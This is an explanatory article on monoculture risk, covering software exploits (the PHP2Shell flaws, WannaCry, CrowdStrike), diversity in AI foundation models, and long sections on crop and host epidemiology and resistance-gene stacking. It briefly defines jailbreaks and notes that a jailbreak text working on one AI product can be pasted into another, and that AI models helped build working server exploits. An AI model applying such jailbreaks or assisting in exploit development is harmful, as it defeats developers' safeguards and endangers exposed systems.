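# Monoculture vulnerability in software and AI foundation models

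## The argument that uniform systems fail together

A monoculture is a population whose members are so alike that they share the same weaknesses, so whatever defeats one can defeat them all. The word comes from farming, where it means a single crop grown over a wide area. Security researchers borrowed it to describe the world's computers, most of which run copies of a handful of programs, and AI researchers now apply it to the few large models that many different products rely on.

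The argument has three steps. Many systems contain the same flaw because they run the same software or descend from the same design. An attack that works on one of them therefore works on the others. Attackers then have more reason to develop such an attack, because they can use it against many systems. People who repeat the argument often leave out this last step, though it implies that uniformity can raise the number of attacks as well as the damage each one does.

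### Flaws, exploits and patches

A flaw, usually called a vulnerability by specialists, is a weakness in a system's design, construction or operation that someone could use to break the system's security rules. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, reproduces a similar definition from the Internet Security Glossary. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to make a system do what its owner does not want.

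Years can pass between the discovery of a flaw and a working exploit. PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. In 2024 researchers found bugs in it that looked worrying, but they could see no way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them, as Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security*. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif built working exploits with help from OpenAI's models. The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade. According to Tredger (2026), in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*, they could let an attacker run code on a server remotely without logging in.

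A patch is a change to installed software that corrects a problem. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, note that only patching or upgrading removes a flaw completely without also removing some useful function. They add that owners often cannot patch at once, because the patch may not exist yet, the vendor may have stopped supporting the software, or the owner may have to test the change and wait for a planned shutdown. Meanwhile, the danger usually grows once a flaw becomes public, since attackers then know where to look.

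A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once on broad data and that many products then use, often after some adaptation. A jailbreak, the AI counterpart of a software exploit, is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is one way in which models from two companies might come to resemble each other. All three terms appear in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risks written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies.

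### Why an attacker prefers identical targets

In the classic statement of how uniformity helps attackers, *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) observes that an attacker who writes a script against one machine can expect it to work on thousands. If each intrusion had to be tailored to a particular machine, breaking in would take far more effort. Only sites with valuable information would then be worth attacking, and their owners could protect them by stronger means.

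Suppose 10,000 machines are each worth $50 to a thief, and an exploit costs $100,000 to develop. If the machines are identical, one exploit brings in $500,000, for a profit of $400,000. If they are split evenly into ten kinds that each need a separate exploit, each exploit brings in only $50,000, so no kind is worth attacking. But if the cost of an exploit falls to $20,000, all ten kinds become profitable to attack, and the thief makes $300,000 after paying for ten exploits.

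So the protection depends on exploits continuing to require a lot of effort relative to what attackers gain from them. Forrest and colleagues assumed this but did not measure it. The PHP case is one sign that the effort required is falling, since AI models helped turn bugs that earlier researchers had failed to exploit into working attacks.

### Three routes to joint failure

Systems with a common flaw can fail together because a failure spreads from one to another, because an attacker reuses the same attack on each, or because the same accident affects them all. These call for different defences, and much confusion about monoculture comes from failing to distinguish them.

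In contagion, each victim infects the next, so the attacker has to act only once. Computer worms spread this way, copying themselves from machine to machine without human help. A virus, by contrast, has to attach itself to an existing program or file to spread, according to IEEE, the engineers' association. WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files for ransom in 2017, scanned the network from each infected computer for other machines that answered requests in an old Windows file-sharing protocol, and spread through those, according to TechTarget's *computer worm*. A worm can't infect or spread through a machine of a different kind, so that machine also gives some protection to the susceptible machines around it.

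Reusing an exploit requires no such chain. The attacker applies it to each target in turn, like a thief who has learned to open a certain brand of bicycle lock with the barrel of a pen and walks along the rack looking for that brand. A bicycle with another lock is safe, but it doesn't protect the one beside it. Variety can help the whole rack by making the trick less worth learning.

The PHP flaws followed this pattern. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17, four days before the patches came out, and reports mass activity soon after their release, when many servers ran outdated versions. Yet the wave of break-ins that many people expected did not follow. Whittaker attributes this to the difficulty of the exploits and to the maintainers, who had quietly given fixes to the largest hosting companies before the announcement,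 but warns that millions of sites and servers remained open to attack. Jailbreaks can spread in the same way when someone finds a text that works on one AI product and pastes it into another.

Uniform systems can fail together by accident, even when they are well defended against attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The outage still halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies, as TechTarget reported, because CrowdStrike's customers included organisations in these sectors.

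That outage complicates simple versions of the monoculture argument. More than 99% of Windows machines were unaffected, so sharing an operating system was not enough to bring them down. The machines that failed also had a second product in common. The fault arrived through the channel that exists to keep those machines safe, and the same access that lets a company repair every computer overnight also lets it break them all that quickly.

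### Ten systems, one expected loss

A varied population of systems can have as many failures on average as a uniform one. If ten systems each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, an average of one fails each year, whether the ten are identical and always fail together or are fully independent.

Ten identical systems all fail together in one year out of ten, on average, and have no failures in the other nine, so the chance of losing all ten in a given year is 10%. If the systems are independent, that chance falls to 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. However, years with at least one failure become more common, with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

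Whether this is a good trade depends on what the systems are for. A region with ten hospitals can move patients if one hospital's computers go down, but not if all ten do. But if ten servers each hold a copy of the same secret file, a thief needs to get into only one, so using ten different kinds of server gives the thief ten separate chances.

The tie in average losses also depends on each machine's chance of failure staying at 10%, and contagion raises that chance. Suppose each of ten identical machines has an independent 10% chance each year of catching a worm from outside, and any infected machine infects all the others. A single entry is then enough to infect all ten, so the average loss rises from one machine a year to about six and a half.

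| | Identical, one common cause | Independent | Identical, with contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number lost per year | 1 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 10% | 65% | 65% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

In December 2005, the security specialist Dan Geer did the same calculation for whole companies in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*. If each of *y* computers has a probability *x* of infection, and one infection spreads to all of them, the chance that the company goes down is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*. Geer calculated that a company with 5,000 computers has an even chance of going down when each computer's risk is about 1 in 7,200. With 100,000 computers, a risk of 1 in 144,000 is enough. These are worst-case figures, since they assume that the company has no internal barriers and no computers that differ from the rest.

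Reuse affects the 10% risk less predictably, because the risk now depends on how hard attackers try. Identical systems offer a larger prize, which draws more attackers and raises the risk. But an owner with one design can spend the whole security budget on it, while an owner with ten designs must split the same budget among them. If that halves the yearly risk for the uniform owner, they lose half a system a year on average and the diverse owner loses one, though the uniform owner still has a 5% chance each year of losing everything. Arithmetic alone cannot settle whether the extra attackers or the concentrated spending has the larger effect.

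### From crops to foundation models

The idea came to computing from biology, where epidemics in uniform crops had long shown how much damage one pathogen can do. Forrest and colleagues opened their 1997 paper with ecosystems, inbred animals and the immune system. They traced the link to security back to 1989, when analysts of the Morris worm, which had spread across the early internet in November 1988, noticed that it could infect only a few types of machine. Geer later named Forrest as probably the first to use the word "monoculture", although the 1997 paper uses "homogeneous". Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) used the argument to criticize the dominance of Microsoft Windows in *CyberInsecurity*, which made it a subject of public dispute. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, applied it to hiring and lending and showed that a shared algorithm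 can make decisions worse even without a shock or attack. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were listing widespread reliance on a small number of AI models among the problems facing governments, because it "creates single points of failure".

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning shared algorithms because of a quick comparison with agriculture. They conclude, mainly from the case of hiring, that the critics have overstated the harm. They have a point about the comparison at least. Blight spreads from plant to plant, but a hiring algorithm that rejects someone at one firm does not infect the next firm, so any harm it does must arise in some other way.

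Forrest and colleagues also tested a remedy. They chose a common attack, the buffer overflow, in which the attacker gives a program more input than fits in the block of memory set aside for it. The excess overwrites a nearby address that controls which instructions the program runs next. The attacker must know the exact distance from the start of the input to that address, which is the same in all identical copies of a program. The researchers modified a compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a runnable program, so that it added between 8 and 64 bytes of random padding to every such block larger than 16 bytes. Each compilation then produced a different memory layout. The change defeated a known attack on a Linux printing program, and in tests on two other programs the slowdown was negligible.

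This demonstration addressed only one attack, and its designers acknowledged that the padding did not change the predictable memory location of the hostile instructions, which the attack also relied on. More fundamentally, they noted, random variation cannot remove a mistake in what the programmer told the program to do, because every faithful copy will repeat it. They also granted that uniformity has advantages, since identical machines behave consistently, run the same applications, and are easier to debug and maintain.

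Geer saw two choices, either to embrace monoculture because identical machines allow consistent risk management, or to avoid it in order to survive. The PHP episode gives some support to each. One exploit threatened most of the web because most of the web runs PHP, but for the same reason, one set of patches, delivered early to a few large hosts, protected many sites. If those sites had run on ten different languages, the attackers would have needed ten exploits and the defenders ten patches. This leaves open whether diversity slows attackers or only adds complexity.

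## Why disease spreads faster through uniform crops and animals

Biologists have studied contagion longer than any other route to joint failure. They measure its spread with R0, the average number of new infections that one infected host causes when every other host is susceptible. An outbreak grows if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Variety among hosts can lower R0 because some of the spores or germs from an infected host land on hosts they cannot infect.

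### How variety slows an epidemic

Lively (2010), in *The Effect of Host Genetic Diversity on Disease Spread*, calculated the size of this effect for a simple case in which each strain of the pathogen can infect only one type of host, and spores from each infected host reach B other hosts. If every host is the type the strain can infect, every contact leads to infection, so R0 equals B. In a large population split evenly among G types, only one contact in G reaches a host of the right type, so R0 falls to B/G.

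Suppose R0 is 6 in the uniform population. One infection leads to 6 more, then 36, then 216. With three host types, R0 is 2, and the same three rounds bring 2, 4 and 8 new infections. With six types, R0 is 1, so each infection leads to only one more and the epidemic stops growing.

| Equally common host types | R0 if the strain infects one type | New infections in the third round | R0 if the strain infects every type |
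|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 216 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The whole argument depends on the condition in the last column. If a strain can infect every type, all six contacts lead to infection and R0 stays at 6 however many types there are. A strain that can infect two types out of six has an R0 of 2. Specificity is biologists' term for how narrowly a pathogen fits one kind of host. Two plants that differ in hundreds of genes still count as one type if the same strain infects both.

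Real pathogens vary in how specific they are to host types. *A Conceptual Disease Cycle Model* (Paplauskas, 2025) describes a range. At one end, infection requires a precise match between the genes of host and parasite, as Lively assumed. At the other, a strain can infect many host types, and some strains can infect them all. Lively had evidence of close matching from water fleas and snails, but acknowledged that earlier models had reached a different result. In those models, host types differed only in how easily a single strain infected them, and none was fully immune. Variety then made no difference to whether a disease took hold, though in one model it could make the epidemic less severe. The models' results differ mainly because they assume different degrees of specificity, so applying them requires finding out which assumption fits the pathogen in question.

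When types are not equally common, a strain's R0 is B multiplied by the share of hosts it can infect. If B is 6 and one type makes up half the population, the strain that infects this type has an R0 of 3, even if the other half contains fifty rare types. Adding rare types therefore gives little protection while one type dominates. A deadly strain may die out once it has killed so many of the hosts it can infect that they make up less than 1/B of the population.

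The formula also implies that a pathogen with many contacts can spread despite a modest amount of variety. If a computer worm reached 1,000 machines from each victim, dividing the machines into ten equal kinds would cut its R0 only from 1,000 to 100. In an appendix, Lively tried a standard epidemic model in which an infected host's contacts increase with population size. In that model, variety alone could not keep a disease out of a very large population, because even a rare type had enough members to sustain it.

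### What was uniform in three crop epidemics

The potato blight, a mould-like organism, reached Ireland in 1845. About a million people died in the famine that followed, and at least a million more emigrated. Many of the poor grew a single variety, the Lumper. Farmers grow potatoes from pieces of tuber, so all Lumpers were copies of one original plant. But the blight also ruined other varieties, and crops across northern Europe, because no potato widely grown there had much resistance. Planting a mixture of the available varieties would therefore probably have saved little. Ireland suffered far more than its neighbours largely because about three million people there ate almost nothing but potatoes. The country also grew grain, but the poor could not afford it.

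The uniformity behind the American corn epidemic of 1970 was harder to see because it lay in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. Companies produce hybrid seed by crossing two lines of corn, and they have to stop the seed-bearing line from pollinating itself. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels. Breeders then found a cytoplasm that made the plant's pollen sterile, which saved this labour, and by 1970 about 85% of the country's corn carried it. Cells with this cytoplasm are extremely sensitive to a toxin made by one strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, and the disease destroyed about 15% of the national crop.

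The hybrids had different nuclear genes and many different names, but this variety didn't protect them from a toxin that acted on the part they shared. The ordinary corn in the remaining 15% of the crop didn't slow the fungus much either, since by Lively's formula it would have cut R0 by only about 15%. The failures in the CrowdStrike outage also came from one shared component. The corn problem was simple to fix because seed companies still had corn with other cytoplasm and went back to it.

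The banana export trade once depended on the Gros Michel, a seedless variety that growers propagate from shoots, so its plants were all copies of a single plant. In the first half of the twentieth century, the soil fungus that causes Panama disease spread through the plantations of Latin America. The fungus stays in the ground for decades, so the fruit companies kept moving to fresh land until they ran short of it. By the 1960s they had switched to the Cavendish, which resisted the fungus.

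The Cavendish is also a clone, so the industry replaced one monoculture with another. This worked for decades, but a different strain of the fungus, which does kill Cavendish plants, has since spread through Asia and reached Latin America in 2019. The banana's history gives some support to both sides of the argument over uniformity, because a uniform population with the right resistance can be safer than a mixed one until a strain arrives that overcomes the resistance.

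### Mixed rows of rice in Yunnan

In these disasters, nobody grew a mixed crop under the same conditions for comparison. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Youyong Zhu and colleagues, 2000) reports the best-known field trial to make that comparison. The trial, in Yunnan in southwest China, tested mixtures of rice varieties against rice blast, a fungal disease. Farmers there grew a valuable glutinous (sticky) rice that was highly susceptible to blast, and hybrid varieties that were largely resistant.

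The team's chapter in *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001) describes their first attempt, in 1997, when they planted different varieties in neighbouring small fields. The susceptible fields still had severe blast. Farmers in another village instead planted a row of glutinous rice after every four rows of hybrid rice, as a few of them had done since about 1983, and blast fell sharply.

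In 1998 the team extended the farmers' pattern to all the rice fields in five townships, 812 hectares. At each of 15 sites they divided a field into three plots, one with the mixture and one with each variety alone. They measured blast by the percentage of dead branches in the panicles, the heads that carry the grain. Blast on the glutinous rice was 94% to 99% less severe in the mixture than in the plots where that rice grew alone. The next year they covered 3,342 hectares in ten townships, with similar results. The hybrids also benefited, although they were just as dense in the mixture as on their own. Their blast was 1% to 25% less severe in the first year and 59% less severe on average in the second, when the farmers sprayed no fungicide on the leaves.

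The glutinous rice also yielded 89% more in the mixture, according to Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, which took part in the work. The practice later spread to 100,000 hectares in Yunnan, and farmers extended it to 26 other susceptible varieties.

*Epidemiology in Mixed Host Populations* (Garrett and Mundt, 1999) reviews what determines how well mixtures work, and may help explain why rows succeeded where fields had failed. Many spores land on the plant that produced them or on its neighbours. If those neighbours are all of the same variety, the disease can build up as it would in a uniform crop. Mixing therefore tends to work best when each variety is planted in small units and the spores travel far, as they do on the wind. Garrett and Mundt expect less benefit against soil diseases, which spread more slowly, though they found few studies of them.

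In the standard formula for a mixture of susceptible and immune plants, if a share *m* of the plants is susceptible, the disease on those plants after *n* rounds of infection is *m*^*n* times what it would be in a uniform susceptible crop. When half the plants are immune, the disease after three rounds is one-eighth of what it would be in the uniform crop. In Yunnan, one row in five was susceptible. If the hybrids had been fully immune, two rounds would have been enough to reduce disease by 96%, so the reported figures are at least plausible.

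The benefit shrinks quickly as the other variety becomes easier to infect. If it is half as susceptible as the first, the same half-and-half mixture still has 42% of the disease after three rounds. If it is 90% as susceptible, the mixture has 86%, a reduction a farmer might not notice.

The Yunnan result was still unusually large. Garrett and Mundt cite an average reduction of about 50% in trials on small plots, and suggest that such trials understate the benefit because spores blow into the mixed plots from neighboring uniform plots. They also mention East Germany, where mixtures went from 0% of the barley area in the early 1980s to 92% in 1990. Powdery mildew and fungicide use both fell substantially over that period. This fits the idea that mixing works better on a large scale, but a national trend with no comparison group can't rule out other causes.

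The planting pattern in Yunnan also changed the physical layout of the crop, as well as its genetic mix. Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2005), in *Panicle blast and canopy moisture in rice cultivar mixtures*, reported that the glutinous plants stood 35 to 40 centimetres taller than the hybrids. Blast thrives in damp conditions, and tall plants in single rows may dry faster than the same plants crowded together. ECHOcommunity, a farming-development network, noted in a summary of the original trial that better light may have helped the glutinous rice yield more, and that some combinations of varieties did not control blast.

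Specificity may account for part of the effect. *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* (2016), a study of terraced rice fields elsewhere in Yunnan, found blast populations specialized to different subspecies of rice. According to the paper, the original trial had combined varieties from two subspecies, so spores from one may have done poorly on the other. *Rice Varieties Intercropping Induced Soil Metabolic and Microbial Recruiting* (2024) retested one of the original pairs and found a smaller benefit. An index of disease on the glutinous rice fell 69%, from 6.36 to 1.97, while the change on the hybrid was not statistically significant.

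The trial gives strong evidence that this way of planting protects susceptible rice, but weaker evidence that genetic variety alone is the cause. A farmer who cared only about avoiding blast could have planted just the resistant hybrid. Mixing was attractive because people wanted the sticky rice, and mixing let farmers grow it while losing less to disease.

### Experiments and wild populations

Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, combined 102 studies to find out how general the effect is. The studies contained 2,004 measurements of the relation between genetic diversity and parasitism, which here means infection by any parasite or pathogen. In 55 crop studies, mixing varieties cut parasitism by about 50%. In experiments on other hosts, mostly invertebrates, diversity cut it by about 20%. Surveys of natural populations showed no consistent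 relation, with an average correlation of −0.03.

The larger figure for crops probably reflects what the experimenters knew as well as the crops' biology. In 54 of the 55 crop studies, they knew beforehand how resistant each variety was and could choose varieties that differed. In 22 of the 25 experiments on other hosts, they mixed animals or plants without knowing their resistance, so some of the "diverse" populations may have contained only equally susceptible hosts. More than half of the crop mixtures with unequal shares of each variety also contained extra plants of the resistant varieties. Gibson and Nguyen therefore call the crop result a best case and warn against extending it to other hosts.

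The null result in nature arose because opposing correlations roughly cancelled out. Some populations had much less disease when they were diverse, and others had much more. Gibson and Nguyen suggest that the same mechanism can produce both patterns. Parasites that do best on common host types kill or weaken those types, which lets rare types increase. Heavy parasitism can then make a population more diverse, so diversity and disease rise together even though diversity is protective.

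The expected link between higher diversity and less parasitism should reappear where something other than parasites sets the level of diversity. For example, an island population founded by a few animals may have little diversity regardless of the diseases it later encounters. In the surveys, island populations did have less parasitism where diversity was higher, with a correlation of −0.46, while mainland populations showed no such relation. The correlation for threatened species was −0.54, but the data included only three of them.

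This explanation is reasonable, but nobody has properly tested it. The experiments and surveys mostly covered different species, and only one pairing of host and parasite appeared in more than one kind of study, so part of the difference could come from the choice of species. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to study the same host and parasite both in the wild and in controlled populations.

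### Parasites with one host or many

If the protection depends on specificity, it should be strongest against parasites that are narrowly adapted to their hosts. Gibson and Nguyen compared parasites with narrow and broad host ranges in their experiments on non-crop hosts and found no clear difference. In May 2026, Paplauskas reached a different result in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model* after combining Gibson and Nguyen's data with those of an earlier meta-analysis. The new analysis used 211 effect sizes from 48 studies of animals and bacteria.

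Overall, parasites did worse in genetically diverse host populations, by 0.29 standard deviations. For parasites known to infect a single host species, the effect was statistically significant, at 0.54 when the parasites had little genetic diversity and 0.76 when they had a lot. For parasites with several host species, the effects were 0.42 and 0.23 respectively, and were not statistically significant.

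The data suggest that diversity protects less against parasites with many hosts, since the overall difference between the two groups was significant. Diversity still seems to give some protection against them. All four estimates are in the same direction, and among parasites with little diversity of their own, the two groups' estimates were close (0.42 and 0.54).

Paplauskas also tested whether outcomes vary more among uniform populations, with some wiped out and others untouched, as would happen if a single parasite strain could infect either every host or none. Across all 211 comparisons, host diversity had no detectable effect on this variability. Among single-host parasites, host diversity tended to make outcomes less variable when the parasites were uniform and more variable when they were diverse. Neither tendency was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between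 them was.

Paplauskas says that the study's limits should substantially moderate its conclusions. Of the 89 measurements on parasites with little diversity, 88 came from laboratories, while 76% of those on diverse parasites came from the field, so the analysis cannot fully separate the effect of parasite diversity from that of the setting. One study of bacteria supplied 49 of the 68 measurements for uniform single-host parasites. The analysis also left out plants, the hosts for which the evidence of protection is strongest.

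The most important weakness is that few of the studies in either meta-analysis had measured specificity directly, by exposing each type of host to each strain and recording which infections succeed. Paplauskas used the number of host species as a substitute. But a parasite confined to one species may infect every member of it, so variety within the species gives no protection. A parasite that infects several species can also be specific within one of them. Potato blight attacks tomatoes too, but some of its strains can infect only certain varieties of potato.

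## Whether mixed hosts slow a pathogen that adapts

The calculations so far gave each strain a fixed set of hosts it could infect. Real pathogens evolve, and plant breeders regularly lose resistant varieties as a result. Xu (2012), in *Super-races are not likely to dominate a fungal population*, describes this as a boom-and-bust cycle. Breeders release a resistant variety, which does well until the pathogen evolves the ability to infect it, and then they have to start again.

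The latest resistance gene to fail is Yr15, which breeders moved into bread wheat from wild emmer, a relative of wheat, in the late 1980s. It gave almost complete protection against yellow rust, a wind-borne fungus, for over three decades, according to *First Large-Scale Breakdown of Yr15 Resistance to Wheat Yellow Rust*. In late March 2025 rust appeared on supposedly resistant varieties in a trial near Sunderland, in north-east England, according to *Major winter wheat yellow rust resistance gene fails* (2025), a notice from AHDB, the British farming levy board. Genetic tests suggest that the new strain evolved from a lineage already in the country. The strain left more than half of the UK's wheat area vulnerable, including the three best-selling varieties, according to the John Innes Centre's *Rapid response launched to tackle new yellow rust strains threatening UK wheat*. By the 2026 season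 observers had found rust that could overcome Yr15 in 13 European countries, as the Global Rust Reference Center's *Onwards spread of Yr15-virulence in Europe in 2026* reports.

A pathogen that overcomes one resistance gene may also overcome the gene that replaces it. A stem rust first detected in Uganda in 1998–1999 could infect wheat carrying the widely used resistance gene Sr31. According to *Resistance Gene Pyramiding in Wheat (Triticum aestivum L.)*, variants of this rust later overcame Sr24 and Sr36, which had replaced Sr31.

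A mutation that defeats a resistance gene helps the fungus little if few plants carry the gene, but a lot if half a country's wheat does. Widespread use of one gene therefore favours the mutants that overcome it, much as a large number of identical machines attracts attackers. Breeders with several resistance genes can mix them, putting different genes in different plants, or stack them, putting several in every plant, which breeders call pyramiding.

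### More kinds of resistance, more places to escape

*Evolutionary emergence of infectious diseases in heterogeneous host populations* (Chabas, Lion and colleagues, 2018) models what happens when a few pathogens arrive in a population where a share *f* of the hosts is resistant. The resistant hosts come in *n* equally common kinds, each with its own resistance gene, and the original pathogen can infect none of them. Each escape mutation lets the pathogen infect one more kind, so it needs *n* mutations to infect every host. Each mutation can also make the pathogen reproduce more slowly.

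Suppose first that a pathogen never mutates, its R0 is 2.5, and half of the hosts are resistant. A single virus particle has a 50% chance of landing on a resistant host, where it dies. If it lands on a susceptible host, each infection causes an average of 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 more. The infections can still die out by chance early on, and in this model the probability of that is 1/1.25, or 80%. The total chance of failure is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, so the particle starts an outbreak 10% of the time. If 20 particles arrive, there is no outbreak only if all 20 fail, so the probability of an outbreak rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

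The chance that *V* particles start an outbreak is 1 − (*f* + 1/R0)^*V*, provided that *f*, the fraction of hosts that are resistant, is below 1 − 1/R0. Above that threshold, which is 60% for an R0 of 2.5, the pathogen cannot take hold without mutating.

The formula does not contain *n* because a pathogen that cannot infect any resistant host does equally badly whether those hosts all carry the same gene or ten different ones. Unlike in Lively's model, adding types does not change the share of hosts that the original strain can infect, so any benefit of variety must come from its effect on how the pathogen evolves.

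That effect could help or hinder the pathogen, because more kinds of resistance mean that it needs more escape mutations, but also that more places in its genome can produce a useful one. Suppose 80% of hosts are resistant, and the original pathogen infects only 0.5 new hosts on average, so it will die out unless it mutates. If the resistant hosts all carry the same gene, a pathogen with a single escape mutation can infect every host, and a mutant particle has a 60% chance of taking hold. With two equally common kinds of resistance, escape mutations arise twice as often, but each leaves 40% of hosts resistant. By the same formula, the mutant's chance falls to 1 − (0.4 + 0.4), or 20%. Escape is a third less likely overall, because there are twice as many mutants but each has a third of the chance.

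| Kinds of resistance | Places for a first escape | Hosts the mutant can infect | Chance that one mutant takes hold | Places × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 60% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 60% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 47% | 7% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 40% | 0% | 0 |

This simplified calculation leaves out any harm that mutations do to the pathogen itself, and any later mutations. With four kinds of resistance, for instance, a mutant with one escape only just replaces itself, but it might gain a second before it dies out. Chabas and colleagues included both factors and found that, across a broad range of scenarios, more kinds of resistance always made an outbreak less likely. The benefit was smaller when hosts of the same kind grew in clumps, which fits the failure of neighbouring single-variety fields in Yunnan.

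A pathogen is most likely to escape resistance when an intermediate share of hosts is resistant. If few hosts are resistant, an escape mutation brings almost no advantage, and the mutant soon disappears if the mutation otherwise reduces its fitness. If nearly all hosts are resistant, an escape mutation would bring a large advantage, but the original pathogen infects so few hosts that it rarely produces one. In the model, the probability of escape usually peaks when the resistant share is at the threshold of 1 − 1/R0. Planting a resistant variety on a moderate share of the land can therefore make adaptation more likely than planting it on very little or nearly all of it.

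### Viruses against bacteria

Chabas and colleagues tested these predictions on bacteria and the viruses that infect them. Many bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR, which stores short pieces of virus DNA and uses them to recognize and cut up the virus. A virus escapes if the matching stretch of its DNA mutates. The team used eight resistant clones of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, each recognizing a different stretch of the same virus's DNA. Unlike the tall and short rice plants in Yunnan, the clones could differ in resistance without differing in other traits. Because it is a matter of chance whether a few viruses take hold, the team ran each treatment in 96 separate populations and checked after about a day which ones contained escaped viruses.

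In one experiment, researchers tested one resistant clone at a time, varying its share of the population from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and adding about 300 viruses to each population. Escape was most common at intermediate shares, as the model predicted, although its frequency varied a good deal between clones. The result was similar in a second species of bacterium with a different virus.

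In another experiment, half of the bacteria were always resistant, and the resistant half contained one, two, four or eight clones in equal amounts. The virus always spread because it could infect the other half, but it adapted more slowly when there were more clones. It escaped resistance less often, and viruses with several escape mutations were less common.

The model matches the experiment well partly because the team designed the model around CRISPR. Resistance was complete, and each escape mutation worked against only one clone, the same specificity Lively assumed.

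### One leap or two steps

*Building pyramids against the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* (Gandon, Guillemet and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of using two resistance genes, A and B, to find which works best. The share of resistant hosts is the same in all three. In mixing, some resistant hosts carry A and the others carry B. In stacking, all resistant hosts carry both. In what the paper calls combining, some carry only A and the others carry both.

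Suppose one copy of the pathogen in a million escapes A, and one in a million escapes B. If the two mutations are independent, only one copy in a trillion escapes both. An outbreak that produces ten million copies will include about ten that escape A and ten that escape B, but it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one that escapes both.

A mutant that escapes only one resistance gene cannot infect stacked hosts, which carry both. In an equal mixture of single-gene hosts, a mutant that escapes gene A can immediately infect half of the resistant hosts. By the time it has produced ten million copies there, about ten of them will escape gene B as well. The single-gene hosts act as what Gandon and colleagues call a "stepping stone", because they let the pathogen acquire the two escapes one at a time, each with odds of one in a million. Infecting a stacked host would require both escapes at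 once, with odds of one in a trillion.

| Arrangement | What resistant hosts carry | Single escapes that open new hosts | Chance of a useful escape, per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | A or B | 2 | 2 in a million |
| Combining | A, or both A and B | 1 | 1 in a million |
| Stacking | Both A and B | 0 | 1 in a trillion |

In the model, stacking always gave the lowest chance of escape. The team then tested the three arrangements with another bacterium, *Streptococcus thermophilus*. Each treatment again had 96 populations, each with 90% resistant and 10% susceptible bacteria. Viruses escaped least often from the stacked bacteria. When the singly resistant bacteria carried B, viruses escaped at least one gene more often under mixing than under combining, but there was no clear difference when they carried A, possibly because the virus escaped A more easily. As the stepping-stone explanation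 predicts, mixing also produced the most viruses that could escape both genes, even though no bacterium in the mixture carried both.

Farmers rarely all switch to a new variety at once, so single-gene and stacked varieties often grow near each other. Zaffaroni, Papaïx and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Single-Gene-Resistant and Pyramided Cultivars of Perennial Crops in Agricultural Landscapes*, simulated downy mildew in vineyards and found that growing single-gene vines alongside stacked ones could make the stacked vines' resistance less durable. Gandon and colleagues cite similar findings from trials in which an insect pest fed on broccoli plants that produced either one or two insecticidal toxins. They also think stacking explains the success of treating HIV with several drugs at once.

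A fully stacked population is a monoculture, since all its resistant hosts have the same defences. In the model, it did better than a population with the same two genes divided between hosts, because a pathogen had to get past both defences before it gained anything. Variety still helped, as an even mixture of A and B did better than either gene alone.

Field experience supports the same conclusion. Single genes against yellow rust mostly failed fairly quickly in wheat, while several western European varieties with multiple genes stayed resistant for more than 15 years (Bourguet 2016, *Combining Selective Pressures to Enhance the Durability of Disease Resistance Genes*). When the gene Yr15 failed, AHDB expected the damage to depend on which other resistance genes each variety had, and some varieties seemed to be holding up. This evidence is weaker than the experimental evidence because nobody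 grew the same genes separately under the same conditions for comparison.

### When mixtures do better

Mixing did better than stacking in some earlier models. Those models mostly predicted which strains would win in the long run, and took little account of how long a strain that defeats every gene would take to appear. Stacking makes such a strain, often called a superpathogen or super-race, unlikely to arise. But once it exists, it is the only strain that can infect the stacked crop. In a mixture, it has to compete with specialists that each defeat one gene. If escape mutations reduce fitness, a specialist has the advantage on its own host, because the superpathogen is also weakened by a mutation that is useless there.

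*Mosaics, mixtures, rotations or pyramiding* (Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues, 2018) is the largest comparison of these effects. It reports 180,000 simulations of rust fungi spreading over about 150 fields for 48 growing seasons. Some fields always held a susceptible variety. The others held two resistance genes, which were stacked in one variety, mixed within fields, planted in separate fields (a mosaic), or alternated over time. Stacked genes never failed when a spore had a one in ten million chance of mutating to overcome a given gene.

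When that chance was one in 10,000, the result depended on how much each escape reduced infection of susceptible plants. With no reduction, a superpathogen established itself in almost every run, whatever the arrangement. With a 75% reduction, one did so in 49% of runs with stacks, 41% with alternation, 11% with mosaics and 9% with mixtures.

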